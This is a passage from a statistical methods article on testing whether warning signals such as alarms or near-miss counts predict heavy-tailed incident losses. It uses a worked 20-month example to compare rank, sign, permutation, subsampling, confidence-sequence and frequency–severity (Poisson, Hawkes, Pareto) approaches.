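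The sign test also works under feedback, where the indicator depends on past losses. For example, a bad incident may prompt staff to report more near misses for months. In simulations with normal errors, strong feedback and a very persistent indicator, the t-test rejected a true null hypothesis 18.4% of the time, while the two sign tests did so 2.9% and 3.6% of the time. Campbell and Dufour (1995), in *Exact Nonparametric Orthogonality and Random Walk Tests*, proved that tests based on signed ranks can also be exact under feedback. But these tests usually assume that errors are symmetric around zero, so they suit incident losses poorly.

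Salehzadeh Nobari (2021), in *Pair copula constructions of point-optimal sign-based tests*, makes sign tests more powerful by comparing how likely the observed signs are if there is no effect with how likely they are if there is an effect of one particular size. The errors must have a median of zero given their own past and the indicator, and must have zero probability of being exactly zero. The best results came from using about 10% of the data to choose the effect, or two months of a 20-month record.

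### Logs and capping

Taking logs shrinks large losses without discarding their size. The regression becomes

log y(t) = a + b·x(t−1) + u(t)

and e^b is the factor by which the geometric mean of losses changes with each unit of x. If losses follow a Pareto law, their natural logs have a standard deviation of 1/α, which is finite at every α, so the central limit theorem applies again.

In the example, the geometric mean is $2.1 million without the alarm and $6.2 million after it, about three times as much. The t-statistic is about 2.0, just short of the critical value of 2.10. A bigger disaster still weakens the evidence, though much less than before. The t-statistic would be 2.4 if the largest loss were $13 million and 1.8 if it were $4 billion.

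The log of zero is undefined, so analysts often use log(1 + y), where y is the month's loss, when some months have no loss. *Logs with zeros* (2022) proves that if the signal changes the chance of having any loss, the estimated average effect can then take any size, depending on the units. Suppose a $2 million loss occurs in five of ten months without an alarm and seven of ten months with one, and the other months have no loss. The difference in the average of log(1 + y) is 0.22 when losses are in millions of dollars and 2.9 when they are in dollars. Read as percentage increases, these are about 25% and 1,700%, although the average loss is 40% higher in months with an alarm. Plain logs don't have this problem when all losses are positive.

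Capping replaces every loss above a limit c with c. A capped loss has finite variance at any α, and the target becomes the average capped loss, which is what an insurer with a policy limit of c would pay on average. With a cap of $12 million, the $400 million loss counts for 3% of its size and the alarm looks significant, but with a cap of $100 million it doesn't. An analyst who has seen these results can pick the cap that gives the conclusion they want, so the cap should come from outside the data, for example from an insurance contract.

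### Weighting by the indicator

Of the methods above, only the sign test limits the influence of an extreme indicator reading. If the average is three near misses a month, a month with 30 still has a g(x) of about 27, so it can tilt even a LAD line.

The problem is unavoidable when last month's loss is one of the predictors, because a heavy-tailed outcome then becomes a heavy-tailed indicator a month later. In such models, plain LAD converges faster than usual, but its limiting distribution is complicated, as *Quantile double autoregression* (2019) explains. Ling (2005), in *Self-weighted least absolute deviation estimation for infinite variance autoregressive models*, solved this by minimising

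Σ w(t)·|y(t) − a − b·y(t−1)|

where the weight w(t) depends only on past values and is small when they were extreme. So ψ(u) is the sign of u, and g(x) is w·x, which stays under control. The estimator is then asymptotically normal even with infinite variance, provided that the density of the errors and its derivative are bounded, and the standard Wald test applies. The target is still the median. *Weighted least absolute deviations estimation for ARMA models with infinite variance* extends the approach to models in which past errors matter as well, with an error that shrinks like n^(−1/2).

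According to *Statistical inference for autoregressive models under heteroscedasticity of unknown form* (2018), self-weighted least absolute deviations (LAD) estimation is always less efficient than plain LAD when the variance is finite.

The Cauchy estimator also limits the indicator's influence, but it leaves the outcome alone. Without an intercept, its formula is

b̌ = Σ sign(x)·y / Σ|x|

Here g(x) is the sign of x and ψ(u) is u. A reading far above average has no more influence on the estimate than one slightly above, but a loss of $400 million has 100 times the influence of a loss of $4 million. The estimator is named after Augustin-Louis Cauchy, who proposed the method in 1836. It gives no protection against losses that follow the heavy-tailed Cauchy distribution.

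Shephard (2020), in *An estimator for predictive regression*, uses a smoother version that handles several indicators and an intercept. With one indicator measured from its average, it minimises

Σ (y − a − b·x)² / √(1 + x²)

so g(x) = x/√(1 + x²), which never exceeds 1 in absolute value. A month with 27 more near misses than average has a g of 0.999, and a month with one more has 0.71. Under least squares the ratio would be 27 to 1. The residual enters in full, and the target is the mean.

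This helps when the extreme values are in the indicator. Shephard measured how 358 stocks moved with the market over rolling 100-week windows, and the least-squares standard errors varied about 77% more than the new estimator's.

With an on/off alarm, Shephard's estimator does not reduce the influence of the $400 million loss. All the "on" months share one weight and all the "off" months share another, so the weights cancel out of each group's average. The estimator gives a slope of exactly $42 million, the same as least squares, and a t-statistic of about 1.1. The Cauchy estimator also gives $42 million when x is measured from its average.

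### Heavy-tailed indicators and heavy-tailed losses

Much of the recent work on "robust" predictive regression comes from finance, where researchers try to forecast stock returns. Shephard notes that most of them believe returns have a finite variance. Their main difficulties are indicators that can be persistent or heavy-tailed, such as the dividend-price ratio, and volatility that changes over time. Incident data pose the opposite problem because the losses are often heavy-tailed and an alarm can't be.

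Two papers allow heavy tails in the indicator but place conditions on the regression errors. *New robust inference for predictive regressions* (Ibragimov, Kim and Skrobotov, 2021) bases its test on the Cauchy estimator and writes each error as a volatility multiplied by a shock. It assumes bounded volatility and shocks with a finite fourth moment, and states that this rules out heavy-tailed errors. *Robust Cauchy-Based Methods for Predictive Regressions* (Ibragimov, Kim and Skrobotov, 2025) makes weaker assumptions but still requires each error to have a finite variance given the past.

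In the abstract, Shephard mentions only finite means as a requirement for a normal limit, but the theorem also requires the outcome's variance given the indicator to be finite on average. The outcome's total variance can still be infinite if this comes from the indicator. Shephard says that dropping the variance condition would take "a switch in estimand", for example to quantiles, and offers a weighted median version that minimises Σ|y − a − b·x|/√(1 + x²). This version puts no moment condition on the errors, but its standard errors require the indicator to have two finite moments, compared with four for ordinary least absolute deviations regression.

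Zhu, Cai and Peng (2014), in *Predictive Regressions for Macroeconomic Data*, use empirical likelihood. For each candidate slope b, they look for the most even set of probabilities p(t) on the observations that satisfies

Σ p(t)·[y(t) − b·x(t−1)]·x(t−1)/√(1 + x(t−1)²) = 0

and reject the slope if the probabilities have to be too uneven. The shocks to the indicator can have any tail index from just above 0 to 2, but the outcome's errors need slightly more than a finite variance. In simulations with 100 observations, their 10% tests rejected a true null hypothesis between 9.6% and 11.7% of the time, even when the indicator had an infinite mean. The outcome's errors were normal throughout, so these results are no guide to heavy-tailed losses.

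*Conventional Inference under Nonstationary Heavy Tailed Fractional Processes & Arrays* (Kasparis, November 2026) develops tests for a wide class of heavy-tailed indicators but still assumes errors with finite variance. Kasparis reports that with heavy-tailed errors, similar estimators may not converge on the true slope when the signal is weak, and that even when they do converge, the critical values depend on the tail. Kasparis suggests LAD or quantile regression as a remedy but leaves it to future research. Frederiksen and colleagues are an exception because they study heavy tails in the outcome.

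| Method | Target | Limits extreme losses | Limits extreme readings | Condition on the losses or errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | Mean | No | No | Finite variance |
| LAD and quantile regression | Median or another quantile | Yes | No | Positive density at that quantile |
| Rank test | Chance that an alarm month is worse | Yes | No | No finite moments needed |
| Sign test | Median | Yes | Yes | Median known if the signal is useless |
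| Logs | Geometric mean | Yes, partly | No | No zeros; finite variance of the logs |
| Capping | Mean capped loss | Yes | No | No finite moments needed |
| Self-weighted LAD | Median | Yes | Yes | Bounded density |
| Cauchy estimator | Mean | No | Yes | Finite variance given the past |
| Shephard, mean version | Mean | No | Yes | Finite variance given the indicator |
| Shephard, median version | Median | Yes | Yes | Continuous distribution |
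| Zhu and colleagues | Mean | No | Yes | Slightly more than finite variance |

An on/off alarm has no extreme readings, so the analyst only has to limit the influence of extreme losses. Least absolute deviations (LAD), ranks, logs or capping will do that. If the indicator is a near-miss count with occasional huge readings, the analyst needs a method that limits the influence of extreme values in both the indicator and the losses.

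### Ignoring the largest losses

The $400 million month accounts for most of the losses in the record, but the rank test treats it like a $6 million month. A critic could fairly say that these tests become valid by leaving out the harm people most want to prevent. The table shows each test's result when the largest loss is reduced, and when it is swapped with the $5 million loss in a month without an alarm.

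| Test | As recorded | $400 million becomes $13 million | $400 million loss follows no alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares, t | 1.06 | 2.41 | −0.93 |
| Logs, t | 2.01 | 2.40 | 0.37 |
| Capped at $12 million, t | 2.44 | 2.44 | 1.24 |
| Ranks, z | 2.14 | 2.14 | 1.80 |
| Signs that agree, out of 20 | 14 | 14 | 14 |

For the sign test, it makes no difference whether the alarm came before the disaster or missed it. The medians don't change either.

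The invented signals A, B and C introduced at the start strengthen this objection. Signal A tripled the mean loss, signal C doubled the chance of a serious incident, and signal B only raised ordinary losses from $2 million to $3 million. The chance that a month after the signal is worse than a month without it, counting ties as half, is 50.0% for A, 50.5% for C and 99% for B. A rank test would therefore pick out B, the only signal that affects neither the mean nor the chance of a serious incident.

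The objection is right that rank tests don't target the mean loss. It is less persuasive as a defence of least squares, which can't provide strong evidence from a single disaster. Ranks discard the size of the loss, but that size is little evidence of whether the alarm predicted it. Permutation and group t-tests keep the mean as the target, but they can't provide much more evidence from one disaster either.

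The best reply to the objection is that ordinary and extreme incidents may share causes, so a result about typical months could also apply to disasters. If poor maintenance makes every loss k times as large, the mean and every quantile, including the median, are multiplied by k, and in a Pareto tail the chance of passing a high threshold is multiplied by k^α. If the factor of 2.25 between the medians in the example applied to all losses, serious incidents would be about 3.4 times as frequent after an alarm if α = 1.5, and 1.9 times as frequent if α = 0.8.

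The 20 months only partly fit this account. If we pair the smallest loss after an alarm with the smallest loss without one, and so on up to the largest, the ratio is between 1 and 3 for the first nine pairs and 80 for the last. If alarms multiplied every loss by 2.5, the ratio of the two largest losses would be at least 80 about 6% of the time at α = 0.8 and about 0.6% of the time at α = 1.5. So either the tail is very heavy, or something besides a common factor affected the losses.

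The tail of the loss distribution can also become heavier after a warning while the median hardly moves. Suppose that losses start at $1 million and α falls from 1.5 to 1.2 after a warning. The median loss rises by only 12%, but losses above $1 billion become about eight times as frequent. A median test would need a very long record to detect such a small change in the median.

The reply therefore requires evidence that the signal has a similar proportional effect at the median and at high quantiles, and that α is about the same with and without a warning. Establishing both takes far more than 20 months of data, perhaps pooled from many companies. Investigation reports can help sooner by showing whether the faults behind serious incidents also caused minor ones. A company whose everyday losses come from software errors may suffer its worst loss from an outside attack, as Binance did, and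 a signal that tracks the errors may not predict the attack. The most direct check is to choose a signal for its link with ordinary losses and test whether it also precedes serious incidents in a separate record. However, it is hard to establish whether minor incidents predict serious ones when there are few serious ones.

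## Keeping the question about the mean and changing the critical values

Ranks, logs and caps limit the influence of a disaster by replacing the mean loss with another quantity. An analyst who needs the mean can instead keep the $42 million difference in the test and replace the usual critical value of 2.10 with a better one. The analyst can look for that value by reshuffling the data, using shorter stretches of the record, or modeling the tail.

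### Permutation tests

If the alarm is unrelated to losses, its ten "on" labels could equally well have fallen on any ten of the 20 months. There are 184,756 ways to place them. A permutation test computes the difference in means for each placement and counts how many differences are at least as far from zero as the observed one. Here 4,822 are, so the exact two-sided p-value is 0.026. The t-test on the same data gives about 0.30.

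The gap arises because every placement puts the $400 million loss in one group or the other, which makes t close to 1 or −1. Across all 184,756 placements, |t| stays between 0.91 and 1.09, so it never reaches the usual critical value of 2.10. The observed value of 1.063 is near the top of this range and exceeds 1.057, the 5% critical value calculated from the placements.

Once the $400 million loss is in a group, that group has the larger mean whatever else it contains, so the other 19 months decide the p-value. The nine other months that followed an alarm cost $44 million in total. Of the 92,378 ways to pick nine of those 19 months, 2,411 give a total of at least $44 million, which is again 0.026. The size of the disaster is irrelevant, but its position still matters:

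| Data | Difference in means ($ million) | t-test p | Permutation p |
|---|---|---|---|
| As recorded | +42 | 0.30 | 0.026 |
| $400 million becomes $4,000 million | +402 | 0.33 | 0.026 |
| $400 million month swapped with the $5 million month that followed no alarm | −37 | 0.36 | 0.997 |

In the last row, the disaster raises the "off" mean, while losses in the other "off" months are still small. Almost any other nine months would have given a larger difference, so the p-value is close to 1.

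The null hypothesis of this test is that the signal and losses are not associated at all, which is a stronger claim than equal means. For example, signal B from the earlier invented table raises ordinary losses from $2 million to $3 million without changing the mean. If we observe ten months after signal B and ten months after no warning, there is an 82% chance that none of the twenty has a disaster. We would then be comparing ten losses of $3 million with ten of $2 million, and the p-value would be about 0.00001. Rejecting the null hypothesis would be correct, because signal B is associated with losses, but an analyst who concluded that it raises the mean would be wrong.

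*Exact and asymptotically robust permutation tests* (Chung and Romano, 2013) shows that permuting a plain difference in means gives a valid large-sample test of equal means only if the groups are the same size or have equal variances. The paper corrects this by studentising, which means dividing the difference by its standard error in every permutation. *Randomization Inference* (2024) illustrates the correction with simulated earnings for men and women with equal means. The plain test rejected too often, while the studentised test rejected at about the right rate. But the correction relies on a normal limit, so it doesn't carry over to infinite variance. It would also change nothing in the 20 months, because when the groups are the same size, the placements have the same order by t-statistic as by difference in means.

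With 60 months there are far too many placements to list, so software draws a random sample of them. If B is the number of draws, the p-value is

p = (1 + number of draws at least as extreme as the real data) / (B + 1)

*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that the added 1s are needed because p could otherwise equal zero even when the null hypothesis is true.

Free shuffling assumes the months are interchangeable. If bad months come in runs and the alarm also stays on for months at a time, the two can overlap by luck far more often than they would under shuffling. The analyst can then keep the alarm's sequence intact and slide it along the losses, wrapping the end round to the start. With 20 months there are only 20 positions, so the smallest possible p-value is 0.05. Shuffling whole blocks of months gives more arrangements, with 120 for five blocks of four months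 and about 3.6 million for ten blocks of six months. Both methods are approximate because they join months that were not adjacent. They also fail if a disaster switches the alarm on for the following months, since the alarm's sequence then depends on the losses.

The permutation test requires no condition on the tail and is exact for interchangeable months, even if the mean is infinite. *Robust Permutation Tests in Linear Instrumental Variables Regression* (2021) simulated a related kind of regression with Cauchy data (α = 1) and samples of 50 and 100. Its permutation tests had nearly correct false rejection rates, but according to the paper, rank tests should have more power with such data.

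### Subsampling

Subsampling tests the mean itself. The t-statistic's limiting distribution depends on the tail index and skewness, which the analyst doesn't know. But t-statistics computed from shorter stretches of the same record should follow roughly the same distribution, so the analyst can take the critical values from them.

To use this for a slope, the analyst first turns the slope into a mean. Müller (2020), in *A More Robust t-Test*, notes that testing a regression coefficient is approximately the same as testing whether a suitable product has mean zero. For an alarm with no assumed effect, the product for each month is

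X(t) = (x(t−1) − x̄)·(y(t) − ȳ)

The algorithm that Frederiksen and colleagues use then has four steps:

1. Compute T = ΣX / √ΣX² for the whole record.
2. Choose a block length b. Their rule is 1.5·√n, rounded down.
3. Compute the same statistic for every run of b consecutive months. There are n − b + 1 of these overlapping blocks.
4. Find the 2.5% and 97.5% points of the block statistics, and reject if T lies outside them.

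For the 20 months T is 1.09, but the critical values depend on the order of the months, which the example leaves open. The rule gives very short blocks in records of this length:

| Months | Block length | Blocks | The test rejects if T is | Effect in T relative to a block, α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6 | 15 | beyond every block statistic | 1.5 times |
| 60 | 11 | 50 | beyond the second lowest or second highest | 1.8 times |
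| 1,000 | 47 | 954 | beyond the 24th lowest or 24th highest | 2.8 times |

The last column shows why power is low. A real effect shifts the block statistics as well as T, and its contribution to each statistic grows only as the number of months covered to the power 1 − 1/α. With 20 months, the effect in T is about 1.5 times the effect in a typical block, but T has to exceed all 15 block statistics. A six-month block may also contain no change in the alarm, so it can't be used to compare "on" and "off" months.

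The method is valid in large samples whether the data have slightly more than a finite variance or a power-law tail with α between 1 and 2, and the analyst doesn't have to know which. It does require that dependence between months fades and that extremes don't cluster for long. However, its false rejection rate was far too high at α = 1.1 in the skewed simulations with 1,000 observations, and the study did not test shorter records.

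When α is below 1, the test rejects only about 5% of the time, because T and the block statistics have the same limit. Frederiksen and colleagues therefore also propose multiplying T by the average absolute value of X, which grows without limit when the mean is infinite. In their simulations, this version could detect an undefined mean if the sample was large enough. A rejection from this version means the mean either differs from zero or doesn't exist.

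### The group t-test

Ibragimov and Müller (2010), in *t-Statistic based correlation and heterogeneity robust inference*, propose a simpler method. The analyst divides the record into q consecutive groups, estimates the slope in each, and runs an ordinary t-test on the q slopes with q − 1 degrees of freedom. Months within a group can depend on each other in unknown ways, as long as the groups' estimates are roughly independent.

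The method relies on a theorem by Bakirov and Székely. If the q estimates are independent and normal with the same mean, a two-sided t-test at the 5% level rejects a true null hypothesis at most 5% of the time, even when their variances differ. Ibragimov and Müller extend the result to estimates that behave like a normal variable multiplied by an independent random scale. That includes every symmetric stable distribution, so the losses can have infinite variance if the errors in the slopes are symmetric. In large samples, the errors are symmetric for an alarm that is on half the time in each group, but not for a rare alarm.

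Using few groups reduces power. Compared with a test that uses the true variance, the largest loss of power is 32 percentage points with four groups, 13 with eight and 5.8 with 16. Each group also has to include months with the alarm on and months with it off, which limits a 20-month record to perhaps four groups.

Suppose the slopes in four groups are 1, 2, 3 and 4 (in millions of dollars). Then t is 3.87, above the critical value of 3.18. If a disaster after an alarm raises the last slope from 4 to 200, t falls to 1.04. As in the ordinary t-test, one dominant value pulls t towards 1.

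In *Inference with few heterogeneous clusters*, Ibragimov and Müller compare two sets of groups, such as alarm periods and quiet periods. *Robust Two-Sample Inference under Serial Dependence* (2025) gives their statistic as

t = (m₁ − m₂) / √(s₁²/q₁ + s₂²/q₂)

where m₁ and m₂ are the averages of the group estimates, s₁² and s₂² are their variances, and q₁ and q₂ are the numbers of groups. The degrees of freedom are the smaller of q₁ and q₂, minus one. This version avoids the need for both alarm states in every group.

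Ibragimov and colleagues handle an indicator with extreme readings, such as a near-miss count, by applying the group test to the numerator of the Cauchy estimator. Their test still requires errors with finite variance given the past. If the indicator drifts like a random walk, the test statistic stays bounded even when the indicator predicts the outcome, so more data need not raise the power to 100%.

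### Modelling the extremes separately

Müller's test directly analyzes the extreme values that cause the problem. It separates the eight largest and eight smallest products X from the rest and treats the average of the rest as normally distributed. Under the null hypothesis, that average is not zero. For example, if 1% of the products exceed 100 and those average 167, the other 99% must average about −1.7 for the overall mean to be zero.

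The size of this shift depends on the tails, and the test models each tail with a generalised Pareto distribution. It then compares how well the extremes and the middle fit a mean of zero with how well they fit other means. Müller chose the rejection rule numerically so that, under this model, the false rejection rate stays at the stated level across a wide range of tail shapes.

The default version needs at least 50 independent observations, and a version that sets aside four on each side needs 25, so 20 months are too few for either. More importantly, both require α above 2, because the test is designed for variances that are finite but hard to estimate. When α is between 2 and 3, Müller proves that the test's false rejection rate approaches the stated level faster than the t-test's does. He also proves that the usual bootstrap, which resamples the observed data, does not improve on the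 t-test in this way, because it understates how heavy the tail is.

Müller cites earlier work by Peng and by Johansson that did allow infinite variance. They estimated the tails' contribution to the mean from the largest and smallest observations and added it to the contribution of the remaining observations. Their theory relies on a growing number of tail observations, and Müller argues that samples of 50 or 100 contain too few for the theory to be a useful guide.

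### The Bahadur–Savage theorem

All these tests of a mean need some assumption about the tail. Bahadur and Savage (1956) proved in *The nonexistence of certain statistical procedures in nonparametric problems* that this is unavoidable. Their theorem applies to any family of distributions in which every mean is finite, every value of the mean is possible, and any mixture of two members is also a member. If a test of the mean has a false rejection rate of at most 5% for the whole family, its power is at most 5% against every alternative in the family, which is no better than ignoring the data and rejecting at random 5% of the time.

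The reasoning is easy to follow with an alarm:

1. Suppose that mean losses are $10 million higher after an alarm, and that some test detects this 80% of the time with 20 months of data.
2. Now give each quiet month an extra one-in-a-million chance of a loss of about $10 trillion. This adds $10 million to the quiet mean, so the two means are equal and the null hypothesis is true.
3. The extra loss is absent from more than 99.99% of 20-month records. The test therefore sees the same data as before and still rejects about 80% of the time, although it should reject at most 5% of the time.

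Assuming a finite variance doesn't help, because the altered distribution has one too. The theorem holds even if every moment is finite.

Losses can't be negative, so an unseen disaster could only raise the mean. Data can therefore show that a mean loss is at least some amount. But *Notes on The Nonexistence of Certain Statistical Procedures in Nonparametric Problems* (Chen, 2023) explains why no useful upper limit on the mean is possible without further restrictions. An analyst needs an upper limit on the quiet months' mean to show that losses are higher after an alarm, so the comparison remains impossible.

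Each procedure escapes the theorem by ruling out the altered distribution or by promising less:

| Procedure | Tail condition | How it escapes the theorem |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation | None | Tests for no association, which the rare loss in quiet months would violate |
| Subsampling | Slightly more than finite variance, or α between 1 and 2 | Promises the right level only as the record grows, with no length that suits every distribution |
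| Group t-test | Group estimates close to normal or symmetric stable | Assumes that each group's estimate is centred on the true value |
| Müller's test | α above 2, with a roughly Pareto tail | Assumes that the recorded extremes reveal the shape of the tail beyond them |

An analyst cannot confirm these assumptions about unseen losses from any record. They have to be defended with facts about the system, such as a contractual limit on transfers or a cap on how much one agent can spend.

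### Checking the result every month

An operator will usually want to retest an alarm as each month's losses arrive, but a 5% test is designed to be run once. If the operator repeats it every month and stops at the first significant result, the chance of a false positive rises well above 5%. With ordinary tests, it approaches 100% if monitoring continues indefinitely.

A confidence sequence solves this problem. It is a series of intervals, one for each month, that all contain the true mean at once with a probability of at least 95%. The operator can look at any time and stop for any reason. Wang and Ramdas (2022), in *Catoni-style confidence sequences for heavy-tailed mean estimation*, construct one for data with infinite variance. It requires a power p between 1 and 2 and a number v, fixed in advance, such that the average of |X − μ|^p is at most v, where μ is the mean. Large deviations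 enter through a function that grows only logarithmically:

φ(z) = log(1 + z + z^p/p) for z ≥ 0, and φ(−z) = −φ(z)

After t months, the interval contains every candidate mean m for which

|Σ φ(λ(i)·(X(i) − m))| ≤ (v/p)·Σ λ(i)^p + log(2/0.05)

The scale λ(i) can use only data from before month i. When λ(i) shrinks at a suitable rate, the interval's width falls roughly in proportion to t^(−(p−1)/p), which is t^(−1/3) at p = 1.5. Wang and Ramdas demonstrate this on Pareto losses with α = 1.8, using p = 1.5 and v = 5.

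They also compared the methods under repeated looks, in simulations of 800 observations with a finite variance but an infinite third moment. Early on, a Catoni interval designed for a single look had already missed the true mean at least once in more than 5% of runs. For the confidence sequences, that share stayed at or below 5% throughout.

The guarantee produces wide intervals when data are few. Suppose the operator in the 20-month example had committed in advance to p = 1.5, v = 900 and a constant λ of 0.0115, with losses in millions of dollars. This v is close to the value calculated from the ten alarm months, so it is not a very cautious bound. The 95% interval for the mean loss after an alarm would still run from about −$76 million to $156 million, which includes the quiet months' average of $2.4 million. To compare the two means, the operator could run a separate 97.5% confidence sequence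 for each and declare a difference once the intervals no longer overlap.

The power p must normally be below α, because otherwise the moment that v is meant to bound is infinite. At the French cybercrime estimate of α = 1.24, an operator could use p = 1.2, but would then need about 64 times as much data to halve the width of the interval. If α is 1 or less, no p works. The basic method also assumes that the mean stays constant, so the operator would need to start a new sequence after an update that makes the AI system safer or more dangerous.

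## Likelihood models for how often incidents happen and how bad they are

The tests of the mean show little about how losses change after an alarm. Incidents may become more frequent, larger, or both. Trout and colleagues argue that the largest losses are growing, but they also report that incidents involving AI agents seem to be getting rarer per unit of use. A regression on total monthly losses would not separate these two trends.

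A frequency–severity model estimates them separately. Suppose that incidents occur at a rate λ, that each loss follows a Pareto law starting at m, and that both λ and the tail index α depend on the previous month's reading x. Losses above a threshold s then occur at the rate

λ(x)·(m/s)^α(x)

If λ doubles after a warning, serious incidents become twice as frequent. As calculated earlier, lowering α from 1.5 to 1.2 makes losses above 1,000 times m about eight times as frequent. Both changes together make those losses about 16 times as frequent.

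Analysts fit such a model by maximum likelihood. The log-likelihood is the sum of one part for the counts and another for the losses, so they can fit the two separately. This requires the number of incidents in a month to be independent of their size once the warning signal's reading is known, and the evidence from cyber losses is mixed. *The Nature of Losses from Cyber-Related Events* (Shevchenko, Jang and colleagues, 2022) found no distinct pattern linking frequency, severity and the number of affected records. *Cyber risk modeling using a two-phase Hawkes process with external excitation* (2023) cites a study that found a strong correlation between frequency and severity.

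### Counts and exposure

The usual starting point for counts is the Poisson distribution, which describes independent events that occur at a steady rate. If N(t) is the number of incidents in month t, μ(t) its expected value and E(t) the exposure, the model is

log μ(t) = log E(t) + a + b·x(t−1)

The term log E(t) is called an offset. Its coefficient is fixed at 1, so twice as much use means twice as many expected incidents, and e^b is the factor by which the rate per unit of use changes when x rises by one. Apart from a constant, the log-likelihood is

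log L = Σ [N(t)·log μ(t) − μ(t)]

To test the indicator, the analyst fits the model once with b free and once with b set to zero, and computes the likelihood ratio statistic:

LR = 2·(log L with b free − log L with b = 0)

If b is really zero, then in large samples LR follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom and exceeds 3.84 about 5% of the time.

Suppose an operator records 16 incidents in 4 million tasks after an alarm and 24 in 12 million other tasks. The rates are 4 and 2 per million. If the rate were the same in both groups, the expected counts would be 10 and 30, so the likelihood-ratio statistic is LR = 2·[16·ln(16/10) + 24·ln(24/30)] = 4.33, and p is about 0.04.

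A Poisson model assumes that the variance equals the mean, but real counts usually vary more. *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product* (2026) reports that usage counts for AI subscriptions have a variance 3 to 20 times their mean, because most subscribers use little and a few use a great deal. These counts measure usage rather than harm, but if incident counts varied as much, a 5% Poisson test would wrongly find a useless indicator significant about 26% of the time when the variance is 3 times the mean, and 66% of the time when it is 20 times. Allowing for a variance of 3 times the mean cuts the LR in the example to 1.44 and raises p to 0.23.

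The negative binomial distribution allows the variance of incident counts to exceed their mean μ. The variance is μ + μ²/k, with k estimated from the data. When most months have no incidents, a hurdle model may fit better. It has one equation for whether any incident occurs and another for how many occur if there are any.

The choice of unit matters here too. The same paper notes that one session with a coding agent can include hundreds of tool calls.

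### Past incidents as the signal

Sometimes the best predictor of an incident is a recent incident. A Hawkes process is a model of events that make further events more likely for a while. With an exponential decay, its rate at time t is

λ(t) = ν + Σ κ·e^(−δ(t − T))

where the sum runs over the times T of all earlier incidents. Here ν is the background rate, κ is the jump in the rate after each incident, and δ is how quickly the jump fades. Each incident directly triggers κ/δ others on average. *Hawkes Models And Their Applications* (2024) illustrates the process with ν = ½, κ = 1 and δ = 2. Each incident then triggers half an incident on average, and the long-run rate is 1, twice the background rate. The log-likelihood is

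log L = Σ log λ(T) − ∫ λ(t) dt

The analyst can test a warning signal alongside past incidents by replacing ν with E(t)·e^(a + b·x), where x is the signal's latest reading. The coefficient b measures what the signal adds to prediction beyond the incident history. This matters for near misses because staff often report more of them after an accident. If accidents also cluster, near misses could appear to predict later accidents in the cluster in a plain Poisson model.

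According to *A stochastic SIR model for cyber contagion* (2026), earlier work found Hawkes processes particularly suitable for cyber incidents, which arrive in clusters. *Estimation of Multivariate Discrete Hawkes Processes* (2023) adapts the model to counts per period and records whether an alarm had sounded before each event. *A competing risks interpretation of Hawkes processes* (2020) notes that counting over long periods can hide self-excitation. If follow-on incidents arrive within days, most fall in the same month as the incident that triggered them, so earlier months' counts help little in predicting later ones.

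Incidents can cluster without one triggering the next. A faulty software release, for example, can raise the incident rate for weeks, and an analyst who fits a Hawkes model with a constant background would attribute the cluster to self-excitation. The usual critical value of 3.84 doesn't apply to a test of κ = 0, because κ can't be negative and δ has no meaning when κ is zero. Analysts can find a better value by fitting the model without excitation and simulating many records from it. Fitting the full model also requires many dated events, and *Modeling and Pricing Cyber Insurance* (2022) calls the shortage of data a major challenge even for cyber incidents.

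### The chance of passing a threshold

A logistic model needs only a yes or no for each month. Let z be 1 if the month's loss passes the threshold and 0 if not, and let p be the probability that z is 1. Then

log[p/(1 − p)] = a + b·x(t−1)

log L = Σ [z·log p + (1 − z)·log(1 − p)]

In the 20-month example, losses exceeded $3 million in six of the ten months after an alarm and in two of the ten other months. The odds are 6/4 and 2/8, so the odds ratio e^b is 6. The likelihood-ratio statistic LR is 3.45, which gives a p-value of about 0.06. With a threshold of $5 million, the counts are four and zero, so the estimated odds ratio is infinite. This problem is common when serious incidents are few.

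If exposure varies, the analyst can instead use log[−log(1 − p)] = log E(t) + a + b·x(t−1), where p is the chance of at least one serious incident. This equation follows from the Poisson model.

The logistic model makes no assumption about the tail, so it works at any α. But it treats losses of $4 million and $400 million alike and can't estimate the chance of a loss larger than any on record.

### A tail index that depends on the signal

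To use the size of the losses, the analyst can let the indicator change the tail index:

α(x) = e^(a + b·x)

The exponential keeps α positive. A negative b means that losses have a heavier tail after a high reading. For losses X above a threshold u, the log-likelihood is, apart from a constant,

log L = Σ [log α(x) − (α(x) + 1)·log(X/u)]

With an on/off alarm, the maximum-likelihood estimates are the Hill estimates for the two groups. The standard error of b is about √(1/k₁ + 1/k₀), where k₁ and k₀ are the numbers of losses above u with and without the alarm.

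Suppose that the losses in the 20 months follow a Pareto law from $1 million upward. The natural logs of the losses add up to 7.27 in the quiet months and 18.23 in the alarm months. The tail index is therefore 10/7.27 = 1.375 without the alarm, 10/18.23 = 0.548 after it and 20/25.51 = 0.784 if the two are equal. The test is

LR = 2·(10·ln 1.375 + 10·ln 0.548 − 20·ln 0.784) = 4.08

which gives a p of about 0.04. An exact calculation under the Pareto law gives about 0.046, so the small sample is not the main concern here. Without the $400 million loss, LR falls to 1.85 and p rises to 0.17.

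According to the fitted model, a loss above $100 million has a probability of 8% after an alarm and 0.18% otherwise. No quiet month cost more than $5 million, so the second figure is pure extrapolation. It is valid only if the same power law holds from $1 million to $100 million and beyond. The next table shows what happens if the analyst assumes that the law holds only above a higher threshold:

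| Threshold ($ million) | Losses used, off and on | α off | α on | LR | p | p without the $400 million loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, including losses of 1 | 10 and 10 | 1.38 | 0.55 | 4.08 | 0.04 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 4 and 8 | 1.65 | 0.67 | 1.94 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 2 and 6 | 2.50 | 0.69 | 1.98 | 0.16 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 1 and 5 | 4.48 | 0.71 | 1.87 | 0.17 | 0.42 |

The result is significant only if the losses of $1 million and $2 million count as evidence about the tail, and it also depends on where the law starts. If the company rounded its losses to the nearest million and the law really starts at $0.5 million, LR is 1.61 and p is 0.20.

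Fitting a Pareto distribution to the whole range of losses can also make the tail look heavier when ordinary losses are larger. In the earlier case where a warning multiplies every loss by 2.25 and α stays at 1.5, losses above $1 billion become about 3.4 times as frequent. But if the analyst fits a Pareto distribution from $1 million upward to both groups, the higher average log loss lowers the estimate of α after a warning to 0.68, even with unlimited data. The fitted model would then predict that losses above $1 billion are about 295 times as frequent after a warning.

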